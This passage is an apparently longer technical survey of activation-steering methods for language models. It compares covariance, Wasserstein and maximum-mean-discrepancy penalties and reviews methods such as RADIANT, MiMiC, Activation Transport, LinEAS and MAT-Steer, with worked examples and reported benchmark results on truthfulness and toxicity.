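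One of the sixteen patched activations in the patching example is (7, −1). Its deviation from the mean is (2, −2) and its gradient is (1, −1), so gradient descent lowers the first coordinate and raises the second. This moves the activation back towards the diagonal along which natural activations vary. Because the penalty corrects the shape of the whole batch, it can also move activations that were already natural. For example, the gradient for the natural activation (7, 2) is (−0.5, −1), so descent pushes it further from the mean.

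### What the two terms detect

For example, the four reference activations (2, 1), (2, −1), (−2, 1) and (−2, −1) have mean zero and covariance diag(4, 1), a matrix with 4 and 1 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The table shows four edits and the squared gap each causes in the mean, covariance and second-moment matrix.

| Edit to every activation | New mean | New covariance | Mean gap | Covariance gap | Second-moment gap |
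|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add (3, 0) | (3, 0) | diag(4, 1) | 9 | 0 | 81 |
| Set coordinate two to 0 | (0, 0) | diag(4, 0) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Reverse the sign of coordinate two | (0, 0) | diag(4, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Set coordinate one to 2 | (2, 0) | diag(0, 1) | 4 | 16 | 0 |

*Steering Large Reasoning Models towards Concise Reasoning via Flow Matching* (2026) criticises ordinary steering because it aligns only the means of two distributions. Adding the same vector to every activation leaves their covariance unchanged, so a covariance penalty at the steered layer can't restrain the steering vector. The penalty's gradient with respect to the vector is the sum of its gradients with respect to all the activations, which is exactly zero.

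A covariance term at a later layer can detect the change if the computation in between is nonlinear. Suppose the next step applies a ReLU to the first coordinate. Without steering, the values 2, 2, −2 and −2 become 2, 2, 0 and 0, with variance 1. With steering, the values are 5, 5, 1 and 1, which the ReLU doesn't change, so the variance is 4. Engineers who train steering vectors therefore need either the mean term or a covariance term at a later layer.

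A common interpretability experiment, often called mean ablation, sets a coordinate to its average. This leaves the mean unchanged, but the covariance term gives a penalty of 1, the square of the lost variance.

Reversing a sign passes both tests, even though it moves every activation by 2. If the model answers "yes" on some task when the second coordinate is positive, as in the earlier example, all of its answers on that task are now wrong. Adding higher moments to the penalty wouldn't help, because the edit produces the same four reference activations in a different order. We would have to compare each activation with its own original to see the change.

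Many interventions change individual activations but preserve their mean and covariance, so these penalties miss them. One can construct such an intervention by subtracting the mean, rescaling the activations so that every direction has variance 1, applying any rotation or reflection, and then undoing the first two steps. For an activation h with 4,096 coordinates, a map of the form Ah + b has about 16.8 million adjustable numbers. Requiring the map to preserve the mean and covariance removes about 8.4 million degrees of freedom and leaves nearly as many.

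The second-moment matrix includes the mean, so a penalty on it detects an added vector without a separate mean term. However, changes in the mean and covariance can cancel, as in the last row of the table. When the first coordinate is always 2, its variance falls from 4 to 0 and its squared mean rises from 0 to 4, so the second-moment matrix is unchanged.

A large mean also distorts the second-moment gap. In the earlier set of four activations with mean (5, 1), adding (1, 0) gives a gap of 123, though the shift is smaller than one standard deviation. Removing all covariance between the coordinates gives a gap of 8. Separate terms for mean and covariance give a penalty of 1 for the shift and 8 for removing the covariance.

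### The covariance loss in domain adaptation

The covariance term comes from domain adaptation, where engineers train a classifier on labelled data from one source and want it to work on unlabelled data from another. The original method, CORAL (short for correlation alignment), applies a linear transformation that aligns the covariances of the two sets of features, and then trains a separate classifier. Sun and Saenko (2016), in *Deep CORAL*, turned the alignment into a loss that can train a whole network:

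ℓ = (1/4d²) ‖C_S − C_T‖²_F,

where d is the number of coordinates and C_S and C_T are the covariances of source and target activations in the current batch. They add λℓ to the classification loss. The formula has no mean term, and its factor of 1/4d² affects the choice of λ. With 4,096 coordinates, the factor divides the penalty by about 67 million, so a weight that works with one convention is useless with the other.

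Sun and Saenko tested the loss on photographs of 31 kinds of office object from three sources: Amazon, a digital SLR camera and a webcam. They trained on one source and tested on another, in all six combinations. Average accuracy was 72.1 per cent, modestly higher than the 70.1 per cent for the same kind of network without adaptation and the 70.4 per cent for the original CORAL. From Amazon to webcam, accuracy rose from 61.6 to 66.4 per cent. In this case, removing the loss by setting λ to zero made the covariance distance at least 100 times larger.

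The loss is still used. For example, *Unsupervised domain adaptation for radioisotope identification in gamma spectroscopy* (2026) applies it unchanged to features of gamma-ray spectra.

In domain adaptation, both covariances change during training because the two sources share one network. Sun and Saenko point out that the network could map all inputs to a single point, which would make the covariance loss zero and the features useless, so the classification loss has to prevent this. An intervention penalty with a fixed Σ₀ penalizes such a collapse directly. If every activation moves to one point, the covariance penalty is ‖Σ₀‖²_F, or 17 in the example with diag(4, 1).

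### The Gaussian Wasserstein distance

An alternative penalty measures how far activations would have to move. The squared Wasserstein-2 distance is the smallest average squared distance that turns one distribution into another, a relative of the earth mover's distance that Grant and colleagues used. For two Gaussian distributions it has an exact formula:

W² = ‖μ′ − μ₀‖² + tr(Σ′ + Σ₀ − 2(Σ₀^½ Σ′ Σ₀^½)^½).

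Here tr is the trace, the sum of the diagonal entries, and the power ½ is a matrix square root. If the two covariances have the same principal directions, the trace reduces to the sum of (σ′ᵢ − σᵢ)², where σᵢ and σ′ᵢ are the two standard deviations along direction i. For activations that aren't Gaussian, the formula still compares only means and covariances, so reversing the sign of coordinate two again adds no penalty.

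The Frobenius penalty compares variances, while the Wasserstein penalty compares standard deviations. Suppose an edit shrinks the activations by 10 per cent along one direction. If the original variance in that direction is 4, the Frobenius penalty is 0.58, and if it is 1, the penalty is 0.036, sixteen times smaller. The Wasserstein penalties are 0.04 and 0.01, which differ by a factor of four.

This matters in language models because a few coordinates can be orders of magnitude larger than the rest, as *Steering Large Reasoning Models towards Concise Reasoning via Flow Matching* notes. If one coordinate has 100 times the standard deviation of another, the same proportional change counts 100 million times as much in the Frobenius penalty and 10,000 times as much in the Wasserstein penalty. Dividing each coordinate by its reference standard deviation before computing either penalty reduces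 the imbalance.

The two penalties also differ when a direction loses its variance. If an edit multiplies the second coordinate by s, the Frobenius penalty is (s² − 1)² and its slope is 4s(s² − 1). The slope is about −0.4 at s = 0.1 and 0 at s = 0, so the penalty provides no gradient to restore variance to a coordinate that is already constant. The Wasserstein penalty is (s − 1)². Its slope is −1.8 at s = 0.1 and approaches −2 as s approaches 0.

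Zoabi, Ali and Wolf (2026) saw this difference in *Hamiltonian JEPA*. They trained a model to predict how a compact representation of camera images changes when a robot acts, and added a penalty to keep the representation varied. With the Frobenius penalty, the representation collapsed within about 50 to 100 training steps, so they adopted the Wasserstein form. Their prediction loss rewards collapse, because a constant representation is trivial to predict. A language-model intervention usually starts near the natural variance and isn't rewarded for collapse, so the Frobenius penalty's weakness matters most for edits that suppress a direction.

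The full Wasserstein formula behaves better than the Frobenius penalty, but it requires matrix square roots, which the Frobenius penalty does not. Singh (2026), in *AEGIS*, estimates that the formula takes about 8.5 billion operations per layer at 2,048 coordinates, and warns that gradients through matrix square roots can be unstable.

### Estimating a large covariance

A covariance matrix for 4,096 coordinates has 4,096 × 4,097 / 2 = 8,390,656 distinct entries. Estimating the reference covariance is still manageable because engineers can keep running sums of h and hhᵀ while the unedited model processes text, without storing the activations. These sums take about 67 megabytes per layer at 32-bit precision. The covariance of the intervened activations is harder to estimate because it changes at every training step.

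The covariance estimated from a batch of n activations has rank at most n − 1. With 256 activations of dimension 4,096, the estimated variance is zero in at least 3,841 directions, whatever the true variance is. The estimate is also very noisy. If the coordinates are independent and Gaussian with variance 1, the squared norm of the true covariance is 4,096, but the expected squared error of the estimate is about 65,600. The expected penalty is therefore about sixteen times the squared norm of the true covariance, even when the intervention does nothing.

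This error would be harmless if it were constant, but it grows with the variance of the activations, so training can reduce it by shrinking them. If an intervention multiplies every variance by s, the expected penalty is proportional to about

(s − 1)² + 16s²,

which is smallest at s = 1/17. A penalty meant to preserve the natural spread would then favour an edit that removes 94 per cent of the variance.

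Real activations are less extreme because their variance concentrates in fewer directions. The relative error depends on an effective number of directions, (tr Σ)²/tr(Σ²). If this number is 100, the factor of 16 falls to about 0.4. But activations at neighbouring positions in a text resemble each other, so 256 positions carry less information than 256 independent samples.

One remedy is to run the same batch through the unedited model and use the covariance of those activations as Σ₀. The sampling errors are then largely shared, and an intervention that does nothing has a penalty of exactly zero. The cost is another run of the model for each batch. The remaining options make the estimate smaller or average it over time:

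- A diagonal estimate keeps only the variance of each coordinate, so 4,096 numbers replace 8.4 million. It gives no penalty in the patching example, where both variances stay the same.
- A low-rank estimate projects the activations onto k directions, usually those with the greatest natural variance. With k = 64 there are 2,080 distinct entries. *In-Distribution Steering* (2025) estimates covariance in such a reduced space, though from desired examples.
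- A sketched estimate uses random directions instead. *From STDP to SIGReg* (2026) penalises the squared Frobenius gap between the covariance of such projections and the identity matrix, to stop a learned representation from collapsing.
- A running estimate combines, for example, 99 per cent of the previous covariance with 1 per cent of the current batch's. This reduces noise, but most of the average comes from earlier versions of the intervention, and only the current batch supplies a gradient.

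Projecting onto the directions of greatest variance can discard the directions needed to detect unusual activations. In the first example of Mahalanobis distance, (7, −1) was unusual because it lay off the main diagonal, in the direction where natural activations hardly vary. A low-rank estimate that kept only the diagonal would discard that direction. Random projections give every direction some chance of contributing, but each projection mixes many directions, and those with large variance dominate it.

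Singh chose the diagonal form partly because the full covariance of the model's 2,048-coordinate activations has 2.1 million distinct entries, while a batch contains only 4,096 token positions. With twice as many positions as coordinates, the full estimate can have full rank, although Singh describes it as severely rank-deficient. The stronger reason to avoid the full estimate is that it is noisy.

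### Distributional Surgery

*Distributional Surgery for Language Model Activations* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) presents RADIANT, an intervention that measures change in the activation distribution by a distance in mean and covariance. RADIANT requires edits to achieve the desired behaviour and, among those that do, chooses the one that changes the distribution least. A penalised objective instead optimises the behaviour and adds a penalty for changing the distribution.

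RADIANT works on attention heads, the parallel units in each layer that move information between token positions. In Llama-2, each head's activation has 128 coordinates, so its covariance has only 8,256 distinct entries. For every head, Nguyen and colleagues train a linear classifier that labels an activation a as undesirable when ϑ + θᵀa ≥ 0. The classifier's training loss is a smoothed false-positive rate plus α times a smoothed false-negative rate. The classifiers in each layer then vote on whether a text is undesirable, and the method edits only the layer whose vote is most reliable.

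The reference distribution for a head consists of the unedited activations that its classifier labels undesirable. Nguyen and colleagues approximate these by a Gaussian with mean μ̂ and covariance Σ̂. They look for an edited Gaussian, with mean μ and covariance Σ, that minimises

‖μ − μ̂‖² + ‖Σ^½ − Σ̂^½‖²_F

subject to the condition that the classifier labels an edited activation desirable with probability at least 1 − γ. The second term is equal to the one in the Wasserstein formula when Σ and Σ̂ have the same principal directions, and otherwise it is at least as large.

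For a Gaussian, the probability condition becomes

ϑ + θᵀμ + Γ √(θᵀΣθ) ≤ 0.

The square root is the standard deviation of the classifier's score, so the average score must be at least Γ standard deviations from the threshold, on the desirable side. A probability of 95 per cent corresponds to Γ = 1.64.

Theorem 1 in the paper shows how to compute the best edit. Writing S for Σ^½ makes the distance quadratic in μ and S, and the condition becomes ‖Sθ‖ ≤ t together with ϑ + θᵀμ + Γt ≤ 0, where t is an extra variable. This is a semidefinite program, a convex problem that standard solvers can solve to its global minimum. From the solution (μ\*, S\*), the intervention is the map a → Ga + g, with

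G = Σ̂^(−½) (Σ̂^½ (S\*)² Σ̂^½)^½ Σ̂^(−½) and g = μ\* − Gμ̂.

This map carries the original Gaussian exactly onto the edited one. Solving the problem takes about 50 seconds per head.

Minimizing the penalty can collapse all activations to a single point, even though the distance includes a term for the change in spread. Suppose activations have one coordinate and are undesirable when they are zero or above, and the original distribution has mean 2 and standard deviation 1. For Γ = 1.64, keeping the standard deviation at 1 requires a mean of −1.64, which gives a penalty of 3.64² = 13.2. Moving every activation to the threshold at 0 gives a penalty of only 2² + 1² = 5, which is the optimum.

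Nguyen and colleagues recognise the risk of collapse and recommend also requiring S − Σ̂₀^½ to have no negative eigenvalues, where Σ̂₀ is the covariance of the desirable activations. If these also have a standard deviation of 1, the optimum in the example becomes a mean of −1.64 with the spread unchanged. The lower limit taken from desired examples preserves the spread, which the distance from the original distribution would not have done.

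The reported experiments mostly use Γ = 15. Under the Gaussian assumption, this corresponds to a failure probability of about 4 in 10⁵¹, which is too small for any dataset to confirm. Nguyen and colleagues tune Γ directly, and in practice it controls the strength of the edit.

### What RADIANT changed and preserved

The main test is TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that people often answer wrongly because of common misconceptions. The score in the table is the rate of truthful answers times the rate of informative ones, as judged by two fine-tuned GPT-3.5 models. The KL divergence measures how much the intervention changes the model's next-token probabilities. Inference-time intervention (ITI) is an earlier method that adds a fixed "truthful" direction to selected attention heads.

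| Model | Score, unedited (%) | Score, ITI (%) | Score, RADIANT (%) | KL, ITI | KL, RADIANT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | 21.15 | 26.52 | 40.36 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Llama3-8B | 32.88 | 35.92 | 37.78 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| Llama2-chat-13B | 51.87 | 57.02 | 63.68 | 0.17 | 0.18 |

RADIANT scores higher on all three models, but it clearly reduces the change in output probabilities only on Llama3-8B. The KL divergences are nearly equal on the other two. The results support a better tradeoff between truthfulness and output change, particularly on Llama-7B, but they don't show that the method generally disturbs the model less.

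On Llama-7B, strengthening the edits by raising Γ from 5 to 15 increased the combined score from 26.14 to 40.36 per cent and the KL divergence from 0.01 to 0.07. At Γ = 20, the divergence rose to 0.18, the share of informative answers fell from 90.75 to 84.20 per cent, and the combined score fell to 36.59 per cent. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the lower score to activations moving too far from their original values, which produces unnatural sentences.

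RADIANT edits a head only if both its own classifier and the layer's vote label the text undesirable, so it should leave desirable text unedited. However, Nguyen and colleagues chose α = 2.5 to avoid missing false statements, and at this setting the classifiers on Llama-7B had an average false-positive rate of 0.78 on validation data. The rule therefore probably protects few truthful answers from edits. The high false-positive rate also means that the "undesirable" reference group contains many activations from truthful text.

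The side effects on other tasks were small. When Nguyen and colleagues applied the map learned from TruthfulQA to another question set, NQOpen, Llama-7B's combined score rose from 17.16 to 20.66 per cent. ITI lowered it slightly. In a creative-writing test, Qwen2-7B-Instruct's Elo rating, based on comparisons between texts, fell from 592.5 to 578.6 with RADIANT and to 554.6 with ITI.

*Representation Surgery* (2024) matches activations to the mean and covariance of desired examples. In a test on toxic text, this method and RADIANT both reduced GPT-2 Large's probability of producing a toxic continuation from 0.25 to 0.09. Perplexity, which is lower for text to which a reference model assigns higher probability, rose from 24.66 to 27.10 with RADIANT and to 30.70 with *Representation Surgery*. This fits the idea that staying near the original distribution preserves fluency, but the methods also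 differ in where they intervene and which activations they edit.

In one ablation, Nguyen and colleagues applied their map to heads chosen by ITI and scored 36.66 per cent on Llama-7B. Applying ITI's edit to the heads their own method selected scored 26.88 per cent, so the map accounts for most of the advantage over ITI. They also observe that the lower limit on the spread improves performance, but they give no figures for it and report no test of the map without the covariance term, so it is unclear how much either contributes.

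### Other evidence from language models

There is little direct evidence for penalising the difference in covariance between the edited and unedited models. *Distributional Surgery* is close to this approach, but it uses matrix square roots and takes its lower limit from desired examples. *LinEAS* trains interventions with a distributional loss that uses target prompts, such as non-toxic sentences, as its reference. *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (2026) weights the penalty on a single edit by a second-moment matrix and doesn't compare batch statistics.

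*AEGIS* uses statistics from the unedited model as its reference, but it changes the model's weights rather than its activations at run time. Singh trained PaliGemma2-3B, a Google model that answers questions about images, to control a robot arm. Before training, Singh recorded the mean and variance of each activation coordinate at all 26 language layers, using 3,000 samples from a visual question-answering dataset. The penalty is the diagonal Wasserstein distance between these statistics and those of the current batch of robot data.

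At each step, Singh's method computes one gradient for the robot task and another for the penalty, instead of adding the penalty to the loss. If the two gradients conflict in a layer, the method removes the part of the task gradient that would increase the penalty. This added about 40 per cent to the training time.

Unconstrained training lowered accuracy on OK-VQA, a separate set of visual questions, from 60.15 to 57.36 per cent. With AEGIS, accuracy was 60.23 per cent, and the robot-control loss fell almost as fast as in unconstrained training. Singh did not test whether the robot completed its tasks in simulation.

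The penalty stayed between 712 and 758 throughout the 1,500 training steps. It was probably this high because the reference activations come from visual questions and the training batches from robot scenes, and activations on the two would differ even in the unedited model. An intervention penalty has the same problem if its reference text differs from its training prompts. Part of the penalty then comes from the difference between the inputs, and training may push activations on one kind of text toward those on the other.

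## Moving activations to the distribution of desired examples

Some methods deliberately push activations on one kind of input towards those on another, which was an unwanted side effect in AEGIS. Their reference distribution is that of the unedited model's activations on desired examples, such as non-toxic sentences. They learn a map that gives activations on undesired examples this same distribution. If the match is good, the edited activations resemble ones that desired examples produce. However, the map works by moving activations away from their original distribution, so it doesn't keep them close to it.

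Matching the distributions also carries over unintended differences between the two sets of examples. If the toxic sentences in the training data are mostly short and the non-toxic ones mostly long, the map moves activations towards those of long sentences as well as non-toxic ones.

### An affine map that matches mean and covariance

*Representation Surgery* derives a map called MiMiC (minimally modified counterfactuals), which has the affine form h → Wh + b. Let the undesired activations have mean μ₁ and covariance Σ₁, and the desired ones μ₂ and Σ₂. Matching the means requires b = μ₂ − Wμ₁. Matching the covariances requires

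WΣ₁Wᵀ = Σ₂.

Many matrices W satisfy this equation. MiMiC uses the one that moves activations the least, measured by the average squared distance, and that W is symmetric with positive eigenvalues. For a symmetric W we can solve the equation in three steps:

1. Multiply both sides of the equation by Σ₁^½ from the left and from the right. This gives (Σ₁^½WΣ₁^½)² = Σ₁^½Σ₂Σ₁^½.
2. Take the square root: Σ₁^½WΣ₁^½ = (Σ₁^½Σ₂Σ₁^½)^½.
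3. Multiply by Σ₁^(−½) from the left and from the right:

W = Σ₁^(−½)(Σ₁^½Σ₂Σ₁^½)^½Σ₁^(−½).

RADIANT's map has the same form but replaces Σ₂ with a covariance found by optimisation. Optimal transport, which moves one distribution onto another with the least overall movement, also gives this map when both distributions are Gaussian. *DiMaS* (2026) uses optimal transport to steer models that control robots.

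If the two covariances are equal, the square root in step 2 is Σ₁, so W is the identity matrix and the map adds μ₂ − μ₁ to every activation. Mean-difference steering is therefore a special case of MiMiC. *Representation Surgery* also proves that adding this vector is the smallest edit when only the means have to match.

In one dimension, suppose the undesired activations have mean 0 and variance 1, and the desired ones have mean 3 and variance 0.25. Then W is the ratio of the standard deviations, 0.5, and the map is 3 + 0.5h. An activation at 2, two standard deviations above the old mean, moves to 4, two standard deviations above the new one. Adding 3 to every activation instead would move it to 5, four standard deviations above the new mean, and leave the variance at 1.

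The map 3 − 0.5h produces the same mean and variance as 3 + 0.5h but reverses the order of the activations. Its average squared move is 11.25 rather than 9.25, so the least-squares condition rules it out. Without that condition, the two matching conditions determine the map only if W must be symmetric with positive eigenvalues, although *Representation Surgery* remarks that they are sufficient on their own.

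One experiment tests whether matching the covariance removes more information than matching the mean. A classifier predicts which of 28 professions a person has from a model's activation on a short biography. Before training the classifier, the researchers map the activations of men's biographies to the distribution of women's. The gap in the table is the root mean square, across professions, of the difference between men and women in how often the classifier recognises their true profession.

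| Model | Gap, unedited | Gap, mean matched | Gap, mean and covariance matched | Accuracy, unedited (%) | Accuracy, mean and covariance matched (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 0.155 | 0.141 | 0.093 | 79.9 | 78.5 |
| GPT-2 | 0.168 | 0.094 | 0.070 | 67.6 | 66.0 |
| Llama2-7B | 0.143 | 0.139 | 0.085 | 78.6 | 78.3 |

Matching the covariance narrowed the gap on all three models and lowered accuracy by at most 1.6 points. Matching the mean alone did little to narrow it on BERT-base and Llama2-7B. The benefit depends on the task. In a second experiment, on tweets in two dialects of American English, matching the covariance reduced bias no more than matching the mean.

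### Applying the map to other inputs

A map from undesired to desired activations is not guaranteed to produce desired activations from inputs that belong to neither set or are already desirable. In the one-dimensional example, applying 3 + 0.5h to the desired activations moves their mean from 3 to 4.5, a shift of three standard deviations. The plain shift moves it to 6, so the affine map does less harm in this case.

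The opposite happens when the desired examples vary more than the undesired ones. If we swap the two distributions, the map becomes 2h − 6. It moves desired activations from mean 0 and variance 1 to mean −6 and variance 4, while a plain shift moves them to mean −3 and leaves the variance at 1.

*Representation Surgery* measured this effect in its test on toxic text. The researchers edited the last hidden state of GPT-2 Large at each step of generation. In the selective version, they edited only states closer to the toxic mean than to the non-toxic one. They also measured the edited model's perplexity on WikiText-2, a set of Wikipedia articles.

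| Edit | States edited | Probability of a toxic continuation | Perplexity of generated text | WikiText-2 perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 0.25 | 24.66 | 22.6 |
| Mean matched | selected | 0.16 | 28.00 | 22.72 |
| Mean and covariance matched | selected | 0.09 | 30.7 | 24.2 |
| Mean matched | all | 0.11 | 32.4 | 23.65 |
| Mean and covariance matched | all | 0.03 | 36.44 | 54.0 |

Applying MiMiC to every state gives the lowest toxicity but more than doubles perplexity on Wikipedia text, while the plain shift raises it by only about one point. This is likely because the shift moves every activation by the same vector, whereas MiMiC moves an activation h by (W − I)h + b, which can become very large for activations unlike those in the training data. Editing only selected states prevents most of the increase, but perplexity still rises from 22.6 to 24.2, so the rule must also select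 some states in ordinary text. This can happen because every activation is closer to one mean or the other, even if it resembles neither set of examples.

### One map for each coordinate

*Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations* (Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues, 2025) introduces Activation Transport, which avoids estimating a full covariance by giving each coordinate its own affine map. A layer with 4,096 coordinates needs only 8,192 parameters, far fewer than a full affine map.

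To fit a coordinate's map, the method sorts that coordinate's values separately for undesired and desired examples, pairs the two lists in order, and fits a line by least squares. For example, undesired values of 4, 0 and 2 become 0, 2 and 4, and desired values of 5, 7 and 6 become 5, 6 and 7. The line through these pairs is 5 + 0.5a, where a is the undesired value. The two sets don't need matching sentences, because the method pairs values by rank.

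Activation Transport maps each coordinate separately, so it ignores the correlations between them. Suppose the undesired activations have mean (0, 0), a variance of 2.5 in each coordinate and no covariance, and the desired ones have mean (5, 1), the same variances and a covariance of 2, as in the patching example. Because the variances already match, Activation Transport adds (5, 1) to every activation and the covariance stays at 0. It sends (2, −2) to (7, −1), which is a Mahalanobis distance of 4 from the desired mean. MiMiC sends the same activation to about (5.89, 0.11), which is a distance of 1.79. Rodríguez and colleagues describe the separate maps as a simplification to save computation and memory, and leave joint distributions to future work.

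The method fits maps layer by layer, running the model with the earlier maps applied before fitting the next one. When suppressing a behaviour, it also leaves a coordinate unchanged if its value lies outside the range seen on undesired examples. This avoids extrapolation, but a desirable activation whose coordinates fall inside the range still moves. A strength parameter between 0 and 1 interpolates between the original activation and the mapped one.

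To test the method on toxicity, they had two models continue 1,000 prompts that tend to provoke toxic text. For each method, they report the strength that reduced toxicity most without raising Wikipedia perplexity by 1 or more. The table includes a version that only shifts each coordinate, and it also lists accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects.

| Model | Edit | Toxic continuations (%) | Wikipedia perplexity | MMLU (%) |
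|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | None | 4.17 | 13.98 | 53.1 |
| Gemma2-2B | ITI | 0.74 | 14.90 | 52.6 |
| Gemma2-2B | Shift only | 0.54 | 14.21 | 51.6 |
| Gemma2-2B | Shift and scale | 0.56 | 14.79 | 51.3 |
| Llama3-8B | None | 5.80 | 9.06 | 65.3 |
| Llama3-8B | ITI | 1.60 | 9.48 | 64.7 |
| Llama3-8B | Shift only | 1.38 | 9.56 | 64.7 |
| Llama3-8B | Shift and scale | 1.35 | 9.56 | 64.5 |

Scaling the coordinates as well as shifting them made almost no difference to toxicity and increased perplexity on Gemma2-2B. It helped slightly on TruthfulQA, where accuracy in choosing the one true answer rose from 21.05 to 26.00 per cent on Gemma2-2B (25.07 with the shift alone) and from 25.46 to 33.22 per cent on Llama3-8B (32.88 with the shift alone). MMLU accuracy fell by 1.6 and 0.6 points, respectively.

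Scaling more clearly affected which strength worked best. In another test, Rodríguez and colleagues steered Gemma2-2B to write about seven concepts, such as football or clouds. The full map worked best at a strength of about 1, where a median of 87 per cent of the sentences contained the concept. The shift alone worked best at about 2.5. ITI produced the concept about as often and with similar perplexity, but at a strength of about 5. The main practical advantage of matching the spread here was that the natural strength of 1 worked without a search.

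### Training all layers together

Activation Transport fits each map to its own layer, without regard to what the edit does further on. Rodríguez, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-end Learning of Sparse Interventions on Activations to Steer Generation*, train all the maps at once with a method called LinEAS. It keeps one scale ω and one shift b per coordinate and minimises

Σ (squared Wasserstein-2 distance at each coordinate of each layer) + γR.

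In one dimension, the squared distance is the average squared gap between the sorted values of the two samples. For the samples 0, 2, 4 and 5, 6, 7, it is (25 + 16 + 9)/3 = 16.7. An early map affects the distances at all later layers, so those distances contribute to its gradient. Like Activation Transport, the loss compares one coordinate at a time, so it cannot detect a wrong correlation between coordinates within a layer.

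R is a sparsity penalty on ω − 1 and b, which are both zero when the map leaves a coordinate unchanged. One part of R sums their absolute values, which returns individual coordinates to the identity. Another part sums the lengths of these vectors in each layer and can remove the intervention from a whole layer. R is the only part of the objective that penalises changing the model. But it measures the size of the change in the parameters, so it penalises a small change to an important coordinate less than a large change to a harmless one.

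The main comparison used only 32 toxic and 32 non-toxic sentences and set γ to 0. The table shows results for Gemma2-2B on the same kind of prompts as before and on TET, a harder set designed to provoke toxicity.

| Edit | Toxic continuations (%) | Toxic on TET (%) | Wikipedia perplexity | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.00 | 13.39 | 14.79 | 53.03 |
| ITI | 1.17 | 7.15 | 14.00 | 52.78 |
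| Activation Transport | 1.60 | 7.76 | 14.78 | 52.43 |
| LinEAS | 0.73 | 4.02 | 15.46 | 52.22 |
| Mean difference at every layer | 0.80 | 2.44 | 23.52 | 26.86 |

Adding the mean difference at every layer reduced toxicity on TET the most, but MMLU accuracy fell almost to the 25 per cent expected from guessing, and a model that writes nonsense is rarely toxic. LinEAS came close to the same reduction with little loss of ability. Its lead over Activation Transport was smaller on Qwen-7B (15.39 against 16.04 per cent on TET), and on DeepSeek-7B Activation Transport did slightly better. Training LinEAS took 564 seconds, compared with 16 seconds for Activation Transport.

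The sparsity penalty helped preserve the model's abilities. On Qwen-7B, LinEAS could leave about 99 per cent of the coordinates unedited and still reduce toxicity as much as when it edited all of them, while perplexity and MMLU accuracy improved. Training for 100 steps made the edit too weak, and training for 10,000 gradually harmed the model, which Rodríguez and colleagues attribute to overfitting.

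They also trained separate maps from generic sentences to five concepts and applied two of them in succession to Gemma2-2B. Because the first map has already moved the activations, the second receives inputs that no longer come from the distribution it was trained on. When steering towards a single concept, Activation Transport produced it in 82 per cent of texts and LinEAS without sparsity in 73 per cent. With two maps, both concepts appeared in only 1.3 per cent of texts for Activation Transport, 16 per cent for LinEAS without sparsity and 19 per cent for LinEAS with sparsity. Joint training therefore accounts for most of the difference. Simply asking the model to include both concepts achieved 17 per cent.

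### Comparing more than mean and variance

Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Attribute Steering of Language Models via Targeted Intervention*, use a loss that compares whole distributions. Their method, MAT-Steer, minimises the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between edited activations x and desired activations y:

MMD² = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 × average k(x, y).

The kernel k measures how similar two activations are. If k is the dot product, MMD² is the squared distance between the means of the two distributions. MAT-Steer uses the Gaussian kernel exp(−‖x − y‖²/2σ²), for which MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical.

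For example, the values −1 and 1 have mean 0 and variance 1, and so do the values −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41. A penalty on mean and covariance cannot distinguish the two sets, but their MMD² with σ = 1 is 0.036. The width σ determines which differences affect the loss. With σ = 2, the value used in MAT-Steer, two activations 10 apart have a similarity of about 0.000004. If most edited activations are that far from the desired ones, the loss provides almost no gradient for moving them closer.

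The edit itself is simpler than the loss. For each attribute, such as toxicity or bias, MAT-Steer learns a steering vector θ and a gate

G(h) = σ(w·h + c),

where σ is now the logistic function, and adds G(h)θ to the activation. It then rescales the result to the activation's original length. One penalty pushes the gates towards zero on desirable activations. Others encourage few active gates on undesirable activations and perpendicular steering vectors. Before rescaling, the edit for one attribute can change the distribution only along a single direction, so it can't correct most of the differences that MMD can detect.

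On TruthfulQA, MAT-Steer raised the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B from 49.91 to 61.94 per cent, while ITI reached 52.68 per cent and LITO 58.63 per cent. On Toxigen, a toxicity test, MAT-Steer raised accuracy from 48.10 to 57.59 per cent, while ITI reached 52.55 per cent and LITO 54.08 per cent. On BBQ, a bias test, MAT-Steer raised accuracy from 51.77 to 60.32 per cent, while ITI reached 53.45 per cent and LITO 58.14 per cent. LITO was the strongest other steering method on TruthfulQA and BBQ. When GPT-4o judged open-ended answers, MAT-Steer beat ITI in 71.56 per cent of comparisons and LITO in 55.82 per cent.

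Much of this gain comes from the additional terms. Accuracy on TruthfulQA was 61.94 per cent with the full method, 59.88 per cent without the rescaling, 57.37 per cent without the penalty that protects desirable activations, and 53.82 per cent with the MMD loss alone. Nguyen and colleagues did not replace MMD with a loss that matches only the mean, so their ablation doesn't show whether comparing whole distributions helped.

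The gate addresses inputs from outside the source class more directly than a nearest-mean rule does. The toxicity gate averaged 0.61 on 100 toxic sentences and 0.08 on 100 neutral ones, and MAT-Steer edited an average of 3.9 tokens per toxic sentence and 0.6 per neutral sentence. This is good evidence that the gate is selective on everyday sentences. However, it is trained only on desirable and undesirable examples of the chosen attributes, so its training doesn't constrain it on other inputs, such as program code.

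To check fluency, Nguyen and colleagues compared generated answers with correct and incorrect reference answers by word overlap, although this measures factual content more than fluency. MAT-Steer's answers were closer to the correct ones in 45.97 per cent of cases, against 41.58 per cent for ITI.

### Concepts with several clusters

Matching the mean and covariance can fail badly when activations form separate clusters. Suppose half of the undesired activations lie at 0 and half at 10, while 90 per cent of the desired ones lie at 0 and 10 per cent at 10. The affine map that matches the mean and variance is 0.6h − 2, which sends 0 to −2 and 10 to 4, so no edited activation lies where a desired one does.

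*Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering* (Abdullaev, Wong and colleagues, 2026) introduces CHaRS, a method for activations that form several clusters. The paper reports that harmful instructions form coherent groups in some models' activations. While developing Activation Transport, Rodríguez and colleagues found that most activation coordinates have a distribution with a single peak. The two findings are compatible because clusters in the whole activation need not be visible in any one coordinate.

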